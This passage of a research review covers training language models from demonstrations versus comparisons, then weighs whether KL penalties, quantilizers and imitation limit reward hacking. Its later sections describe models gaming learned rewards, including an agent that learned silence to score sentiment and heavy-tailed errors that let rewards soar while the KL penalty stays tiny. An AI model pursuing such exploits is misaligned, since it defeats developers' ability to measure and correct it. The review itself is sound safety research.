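Multiplication prevents the worst outcome in the accuracy example, because a wrong answer can no longer earn more than a correct one. But a model can still earn more by resembling the expert, even if it passes the test less often. A model that passes 90% of the time with an average critic score of 0.3 earns 0.27, while one that passes 60% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.30. That trade may be acceptable if human style is part of the goal, as with small repairs to someone else's program, but it is a poor one if the unfamiliar answers are better.

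The human stories were still better than the model's in 78% of comparisons, so this experiment doesn't test demonstrations that are worse than the model's own answers either. A direct test would start with a model whose answers judges already prefer to the demonstrator's, and measure whether critic training makes the model better or worse. If it makes the model worse, the developer could ask judges to compare the model's answer with the demonstration without knowing who wrote each, and train the critic on their verdicts. That would remove the bias towards the expert, but the critic would then be learning from ordinary comparisons in which one of the answers is a demonstration.

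## Evidence on models that write better than their demonstrators

Models trained on comparisons outperformed some human demonstrators as early as 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries written by the posters themselves as demonstrations. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only on the human summaries, 43% of the time.

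Length explains some of this, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. But a version with 6.7 billion parameters still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. Judges gave the top mark to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the human ones.

The Reddit users could probably have written better summaries, since people have little reason to polish a one-line summary of their own post. On news articles, judges even preferred the article's first three sentences to the human reference summary. A developer can replace careless demonstrations by paying for careful ones, but that doesn't work when the best answer is beyond what the writers can produce.

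### Translation

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared human reference translations with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They used about 2,000 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages. Two neural networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation against the source text without using a reference.

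| Translation | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reference | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

The human references scored lowest for translations into English and highest, by a small margin, for translations out of English. These scores were computed automatically. They tend to agree with human ratings, but no person compared the translations in this test.

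The benchmark probably accounts for some of the difference between the two directions. Its sentences were originally in English, and people translated them into the other languages. When the models translated into English, they were therefore translating a human translation back, and the English "reference" was the original sentence.

Xu and colleagues give an example of a flawed reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where the CEP is Haiti's electoral council and Martelly was the country's president. The Chinese version wrongly says that Martelly was selected for the council for the fifth time. Both models translate this mistake into fluent English and spell out the council's name, so a scorer given only the Chinese would reasonably rate their translations higher. The results for translation out of English are a fairer test of human translators, and there the humans were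 still slightly ahead.

Whether the human or the model translation scored higher also varied from sentence to sentence, which the averages don't show. When translating from English, the models outscored the human translations on 35% to 49% of sentences, depending on the model and the scorer. When translating into English, they did so on 54% to 79%. Using only the human translations, or only the models', would therefore discard many of the higher-scoring ones.

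For each sentence, Xu and colleagues instead used the highest-scoring of the three translations as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They then trained ALMA on these pairs with a preference loss plus an imitation term on the chosen response. The resulting model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of a translation competition. However, two of the three networks used to score it were also used to pick the training pairs, so the evaluation favours the method.

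### Professional writing

By 2025 and 2026, models were also better than professionals at some kinds of writing. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated plans for handling research data, a routine part of US grant applications. They rated a GPT model's plans above the human-written samples, and a Llama model's plans about the same as the human-written ones. Only three of the 21 recognised the GPT plan as a model's work.

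In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both ordinary users and therapists rated models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality measured. Expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) preferred models' advice on well-being to the top-voted human comments on 50 Reddit posts. They often recognised the advice as AI-written and still preferred it. But they also rated GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure, so the ratings may reflect tone more than ability.

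In chemistry, by contrast, *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) found that evaluators who didn't know the source of each response preferred human experts' responses to those of a small fine-tuned model, by 57% to 43%. Stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

All these comparisons measure qualities that a reader can judge from the text alone. For example, a reader can tell whether an answer to a distressed person is clear and respectful, but not whether following it would help.

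People have two limits: the best answer they can write and the best answer they can reliably judge. While a model is below the first limit, people can write better answers for it to learn from. Once it passes that limit, their demonstrations are worse than its own answers, but their comparisons can still guide it. Past the second limit, they can't reliably tell which of its answers is better either. The data plans seem to fall between the two limits. The therapists' ratings may too, if readers can judge such answers at all.

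### Learning from a weak demonstrator and a weak judge

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when people are unreliable at both writing and judging. In place of people, they used a small model to write the demonstrations and a classifier built from the same model to judge the comparisons. A larger model then learned from both. The tasks have known answers or references, so the researchers could measure how good the larger model actually became.

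| Task | Demonstrator and judge | Learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 2 billion | 70 billion |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | 2 billion | 7 billion |

In all four settings, SFT on the weak demonstrations produced a model better than its demonstrator, which is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. A likely reason is that many of the demonstrator's errors follow no pattern the learner could pick up, so on new problems the learner relies on what it learned in pretraining. But the learner did copy some errors, and it performed far worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

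DPO did little or nothing to close that gap and sometimes made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the weak judge with one that always picked the better answer, DPO improved the model even from the same flawed starting point, so the main problem was the weak judge's unreliable verdicts.

Tuning couldn't solve the problem because of the KL penalty. A weak penalty worked best when the verdicts were perfect, because it let the model move furthest from its flawed starting point. When the verdicts were unreliable, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and the model improved only within a narrow range of strong penalties. But a strong penalty also preserves the errors learned in SFT.

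Lowering $\beta$ moves the KL-penalised optimum further towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model uses a wrong method 90% of the time after SFT, and the learned reward mistakenly scores that method one point higher than the correct one. The correct method's share then falls from 10% to 4% at $\beta=1$, and to almost zero at $\beta=0.1$. No single value of $\beta$ both corrects the errors from SFT quickly and protects the model from the judge's errors.

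### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues' remedy, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to decide which text the model should copy. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on, so that it can't just repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
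4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Train a new model from the original pretrained one on the updated dataset.

Retraining from scratch lets the new model differ a lot from the previous one without a weak KL penalty. After one round, models trained this way were much further from the first SFT model than those trained with DPO. A wrong verdict also does limited damage, because it adds one bad example to the dataset and SFT still works with some bad examples.

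ILR outperformed DPO in all four simulated settings. On GSM8K, its gains were larger for the 70-billion-parameter learner than for the smaller one. The differences were modest, though. Over all rounds, both methods scored roughly between 66% and 72% in the second setting, 36% and 44% in the third, and 59% and 67% in the fourth. The table shows accuracy in the first setting, along with some attempts to improve DPO's results.

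| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, comparing the model's answers with the demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO with a loss that allows for wrong verdicts (cDPO) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The second row uses the same kind of pairs as ILR, so ILR's advantage seems to come from what it does with the verdicts. The third row's loss function assumes that verdicts are wrong at random, but this judge's errors were probably systematic, because a small model tends to miss the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

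A simple count shows why a poor judge can still be useful. Suppose that $a$ of the proposed replacements would turn a wrong demonstration into a right one, that $b$ would do the reverse, and that the judge is correct with probability $q$. The number of correct demonstrations then rises whenever

$$q\,a>(1-q)\,b$$

With $a=b=200$ and a judge who is right 60% of the time, a round adds 120 correct demonstrations and removes 80. But the judge is still necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without a judge, performance fell in all four settings, even though the models' answers on new prompts were typically better than the demonstrations. They suggest that training on unfiltered model output may cause quality to collapse gradually.

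### The same test with hurried people

Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B and used GPT-4o as the final judge. Over two rounds, ILR improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO improved it slowly when the KL penalty was strong. When the penalty was weak, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

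For more than 20% of the questions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. In one case, the instruction was to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method. The human demonstration described an unmapped forest in nature, and a worker replaced it with the model's correct explanation.

That worker couldn't explain a random forest, or didn't have time to, but could recognise a good explanation. In this study the demonstrations were poor and the judging was fairly good. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Time pressure may cause different errors from a real lack of ability. They also tested only DPO, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might cope better or worse.

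### Two weak answers in the right order

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found DPO much more useful, although their pairs contained only weak answers. They started with Tülu 3, a public recipe for post-training an eight-billion-parameter model. In the original recipe, a pool of 22 models, some very strong, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced the pool and the judge with two small models from the same family, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen response and the smaller model's as the rejected one.

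The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. The second column gives the average for the model that wrote the chosen responses.

| Preference data | Writer of chosen responses | Learner after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Tülu 3 after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various | 63.0 |

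The best pair matched the original data even though its stronger member was only about as good as the learner on average. But the Qwen model scored 63% on competition mathematics and the learner 31%, so the learner may have picked up some of that skill directly. The Llama pair gives a cleaner result on GSM8K, because the better Llama scored 75.7% and the learner 76.0%. DPO on this pair raised the learner's score to 81.5%, whereas SFT on the better Llama's answers lowered it to 70.3%.

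Pan, Cai and colleagues derived a formula that helps explain this result. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO's ideal solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If each GSM8K answer is either right or wrong and $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the learner's odds of being right by the ratio of the two Llamas' odds. The better Llama's odds are 3.1 to 1 and the weaker one's are 0.8 to 1, so the learner's odds of 3.2 to 1 grow by a factor of 3.9, which would take its accuracy to about 92%. Training achieved only part of this gain, but the formula shows how a learner can end up better than both models that wrote its data. SFT would aim for the better Llama's accuracy of 75.7%.

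Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the learner, the better teacher and the worse one. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be their errors, meaning the parts of their unit-length directions at right angles to the ideal. Training can improve the learner if

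$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, and it depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either is. Mistakes that both teachers make cancel out of $e_c-e_r$, and unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with many dimensions, so the right side is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a learner that is 80% accurate. Real models' errors aren't random, though, especially when the models have trained on similar text.

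### Does reliable ordering explain the difference?

Ye and colleagues' judge had a harder task than the size rule because it compared two answers from the same model, which are often about equally good. The size rule was applied to answers from a three-billion-parameter model and one half its size, which differ enough that model size is a good guide to which answer is better. The rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts did not produce a better model (62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule's labels).

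Both sets of experiments suggest that it matters which answer in each pair is marked as better. Correct verdicts made DPO work for Ye and colleagues. Even with the weak judge, training on only the 15% of verdicts it was most confident about gave 36% accuracy after one round, compared with 32% when they used all the verdicts. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers instead lowered the average to 63.2.

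The absolute quality of the chosen responses also matters, up to a point. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses consistently improved DPO's results, even when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed constant, while changing the rejected responses made little difference. They doubt that a model can become much better than its chosen responses. By their formula, they are right when the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, because the solution is then $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses, but not when the rejected responses are worse than the reference model's. Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses much worse than the learner's own brought smaller gains, but that the benefit of better ones levelled off once they were about as good as the learner's.

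Which answer is preferred matters less in reasoning tasks. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, confirmed that pairs from two weak reasoning models improved an eight-billion-parameter learner about as much as checked pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the better weak model's answers made the learner worse. They then built pairs from one model's solutions, with every combination of right and wrong final answers. Every combination, even preferring a wrong solution to a right one, raised the learner's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that much of the learner's gain comes from the quality of the reasoning, which the final answer reflects only loosely.

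The most serious challenge comes from pairs that are in the right order for a reason the learner shouldn't learn. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger one shows some habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, that habit alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

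$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a learner can get 80% of the pairs right by looking for bullet points. More data won't help, because the added pairs will have the same pattern. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a learner that started out using bullet points in half its answers would end up using them in 95% at $\beta=1$.

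Geng and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in a test where style was the goal. They used DPO to train a model that wrote about six bold headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. After training, it wrote 81 per answer. SFT on the answers with three headings would have moved it to 4.4. DPO can therefore push a model far beyond its examples in whatever way the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones, whether or not that improves the model's answers.

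Curci and colleagues tested the size rule on a different set of prompts, with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as the learner. Training on data from many models with a judge raised its average score by 4.8 points, while training on data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. Six other learners also did worse with a single pair than with the judged data. Using answers from more models helped most of these six somewhat, even without a judge, because a habit that appears in the better answer in one pair may appear in the worse answer in another.

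How reliably the better answer in each pair was labeled as better thus explains much of why DPO failed in one experiment and succeeded in the other, but the two answers also have to differ mainly in quality. The learners' earlier training may also have contributed, since Geng and colleagues' learner had already been through SFT on strong data, whereas Ye and colleagues' had learned from its weak demonstrator. A direct test would be to train Ye and colleagues' learner on pairs that each contain one answer from its demonstrator and one from a still weaker model.

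Text that no longer helps a model as a demonstration may still help as the preferred response in a comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while DPO on the same reasoning paired with worse responses improved it. A developer with outdated human demonstrations could try pairing them with worse responses too, though none of these experiments used human text in this way.

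### When the demonstrator catches up with the judge

If comparisons help because they add information from the judge that the demonstrations lack, better demonstrations should reduce the benefit. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this using models both to write the demonstrations and to judge the comparisons. A common recipe at the time was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, followed by DPO on comparisons judged by the stronger GPT-4.

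In one study that used the same prompts for each method, training on comparisons raised most models' win rates by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better without comparisons. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, training on comparisons added little or nothing after SFT. Results were similar when Claude filled both roles. SFT did this well even though GPT-4 or Claude also judged the final answers, which should have favoured models trained on the same judge's comparisons.

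They explain this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even a judge who always picks the better answer rarely sees an excellent one when comparing only the student's answers, so learning from those comparisons improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher. Copying the teacher brings the student closer. Learning from comparisons could work better than copying if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile.

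Comparing two answers can also take a model more computation than writing one, because it has to read both. If a stronger model is available, it can therefore make sense to collect answers from it before collecting comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to human feedback. They suggest that people often prefer detailed answers that they wouldn't bother to write or don't know enough to write. GPT-4 could write answers as good as the ones it preferred, but people often can't, so comparisons can teach a model to write better answers than their demonstrations would. The strongest model in a field also has no better model to copy, so its developer is closer to the position of Stiennon and colleagues, whose judges preferred the model's summaries to those written by people.

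### When people can neither write the answer nor judge it

People judge work less reliably as it gets harder to assess. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between short summaries. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

How often judges agree gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. If one answer really is better and each judge independently picks it with probability $q$, two judges agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 73% then corresponds to an accuracy of 84%, and agreement of 58% to 70%. Measured in bits, a verdict that is right 70% of the time carries about a third as much information as one right 84% of the time.

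More judges can make up for this if their errors are independent. A majority of five judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. But if they all mistake length for depth, the majority will too, and their comparisons will do harm by training the model to write longer reports. Comparisons from judges who are only guessing teach the model little.

Replacing the people with models doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. This is encouraging, but ten pairs is a very small sample. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers about biomedical papers. The models' answers overlapped with each expert's about as much as the experts' overlapped with one another, but they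 overlapped more with other models' answers. Several models may therefore agree because they share an error.

A person who can't solve a problem can still demonstrate what kind of answer they want, how cautious it should be and which requests to refuse. Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that flawed demonstrations can bring out abilities the model already has. But such demonstrations can't supply the solution, and the model will copy any consistent error they contain. Once the model has learned the form of the answer, copying more of them does little to improve the substance.

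ILR has the same limit. If the judge is guessing, $q$ is one half, and the judge no longer separates good replacements from bad ones. ILR is then close to replacing demonstrations without a judge, which made every model worse.

Geng and colleagues suggest training models beyond human level on comparisons between answers that people can still judge, in the hope that the model will continue in the same direction. Their experiments show that a model can do better than both answers in a pair, but they used benchmarks with known answers or an established judge, so the researchers could check whether it had improved. The model that wrote 81 headings had also continued in the direction of its pairs. When nobody can judge the final answers, people would have trouble telling improvement from a result like that one. A developer in that position will probably learn more from careful comparisons on easier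 problems, or on individual steps that people can follow, than from collecting more judgments of answers that people can't follow.

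## Evidence on whether staying close to human examples limits reward hacking

A demonstration can be useful for safety even when it is worse than a model's own answer, because it still shows what an ordinary answer looks like. Every learned reward has flaws, and a model that searches hard enough for a high score may find them. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way they didn't intend. People who write answers by hand rarely produce such exploits, because they aren't trying to raise a reward model's score. A developer might therefore keep a model close to human behaviour to reduce exploits, even if its answers are somewhat worse.

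The effect of staying close depends on what the model stays close to: text that people wrote, an SFT model trained on that text (the usual reference for a KL penalty), or a set of approved outputs, such as the chosen responses in a preference dataset, many of them written by a model. An exploit that no person would write can still have a small probability under the SFT model, and it may be among the approved outputs if it fooled a judge.

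### Sampling from the better human answers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor worked out a version of the safety argument for human behaviour itself. *New paper*, a 2015 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises it. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, picks an action at random from the top share $q$ of a base distribution $\gamma$, ranked by expected score, instead of taking the action with the highest expected score. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

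The guarantee takes one step to derive. A quantilizer spreads all its probability over a share $q$ of the base distribution, so it makes no answer more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(y)]$$

If the agent samples from the top 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which answers cause it. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

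Suppose one human answer in a thousand contains an exploit that always gets the top score but does 1,000 points of harm. The other answers have values spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and the reward model ranks them correctly.

| Share sampled from ($q$) | Exploits among the outputs | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (copies people) | 0.1% | 49 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 73 |
| 10% | 1% | 84 |
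| 1% | 10% | −10 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1,000 |

Moderate selection for high scores achieves most of the available improvement, but strong selection eliminates it. An agent that only maximised the score would always choose the exploit.

The argument depends on people rarely doing the harmful thing. According to *when to use quantilization*, the intuition is that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an exploit takes three unusual steps and the agent samples separately from the top tenth at each step, it can become up to a thousand times more likely.

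The guarantee also limits a model that has become more capable than its demonstrators. A quantilizer over human answers only writes answers that people would sometimes write, so it can't use a proof technique that none of them know.

A KL penalty is a looser limit than a quantilizer because it restricts only an average. The quantilizer with $q=10\%$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, from the human distribution. Another model with no greater divergence could write the one-in-a-thousand exploit 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

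An imitation term gives even less protection than a KL penalty. If a model writes an exploit in 10% of its answers and otherwise writes exactly as people do, its average loss on human demonstrations rises by only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, because the demonstrations contain no exploits. If the reference model gives the exploit a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence for the same behaviour is about 1.06, ten times as large.

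### How true quality rises and falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation concern distance from an SFT model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started with GPT-3 models that had been through SFT on the human demonstrations for InstructGPT. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and check smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the language model against a small reward model and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

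They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method resembles a quantilizer because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten samples and about 10 for 60,000.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

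$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the weights on imitation and the KL penalty. In both formulas the true score rises, peaks and falls, while the small reward model's score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far out, all the improvement is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

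Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

At a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score, which measured true quality. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

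Distance from the SFT model predicted harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helped that this model had been trained to imitate people. Every run started from the same human demonstrations, so there was nothing to compare them with. A six-billion-parameter starting model wrote better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the better imitator could not be optimised any further before its answers got worse.

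Collecting fresh comparisons may be a substitute for keeping the model close to human examples. If a developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an additional improvement of $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would bring 2.4 times as much improvement as one. Gao and colleagues derived this result under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

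Later work found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in the true score and may have made it worse. The effect of the number of comparisons is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no explicit law for it.

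### An imitator is not the person it imitates

A KL penalty keeps a model close to a second model that imitates people, and developers hope that this also keeps it close to human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty can fail to do this even when the second model imitates people very well.

Keeping a model close to an imitator of people doesn't necessarily keep it close to people, partly because KL divergence depends on direction. Training the imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{people})$. Suppose people never do something and the imitator does it once in a thousand times. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is only about 0.001.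 If the model does it 43% of the time, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is about 2.3, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{people})$ is infinite.

The other reason is that even an ideal imitator can't rule out extreme reward-seeking in new situations. Suppose it considers every possible account of how people behave and favours the simpler ones. For each ordinary account, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue the reward at all costs. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the second takes only a little longer to write down, the imitator must still give it some probability.

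A model in training can exploit that belief by waiting for a new event and then acting on the second account. If the imitator assigns that account a probability of 1/1000, the penalty for switching is at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and it applies only once. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the model pursues the reward or how much human data the imitator was trained on. More data makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

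They looked for a similar effect in a real language model. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, played a student. A second copy, the agent, played the teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for the whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation and used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's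 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

A divergence budget of 10 nats allows a model to always do something that its reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data are silent even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the reference model that imitates them. The agent's empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

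The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent settled on silence, which was simple and earned high reward, but it didn't wait for a new event before doing so. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, whereas the experiment used a base model as the reference. An SFT model would probably have given repeated silence a lower probability, because it predicts a narrower range of teacher behaviour, but it too would only approximate what people do.

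A quantilizer built on a learned imitator has the same problem, because the limit on its expected harm is a multiple of the imitator's expected harm, not the human demonstrators'.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator gives it. If three plausible accounts put an action at 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. Its probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. With high probability, the imitator never rates an action as more likely than the real demonstrator would, so a system that stays within some distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding radically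 inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a different weakness that would remain even if the reference imitated people perfectly. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. Whether the weakness appears depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential function.

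When reward errors have heavy tails, a model can gain an arbitrarily large reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. It does this by producing increasingly rare answers with increasingly large errors. Suppose a share $1/t^2$ of the reference model's answers have an error above $t$, and the trained model writes such answers with probability $10/t$. This raises the average reward by at least 10 points in every row below.

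| Error above | Share under the reference | Share under the trained model | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.001 |

In the last row, 9,999 answers out of 10,000 are no better than before. The penalty is therefore close to zero, and the developer sees an excellent score from a model that has hardly improved. If the share of errors above $t$ instead falls exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the penalty for the same trick is close to 10 nats however large $t$ is.

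Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and if true quality and the error are independent and both light-tailed. They think independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on a particular kind of answer.

They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On answers from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found little to exploit. A model that used the best string in 1% of its answers would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This failure was therefore more a risk for future rewards than a problem with those in use in 2024. A developer can rule it out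 with a bounded reward, such as a pass or fail from a program that checks answers.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

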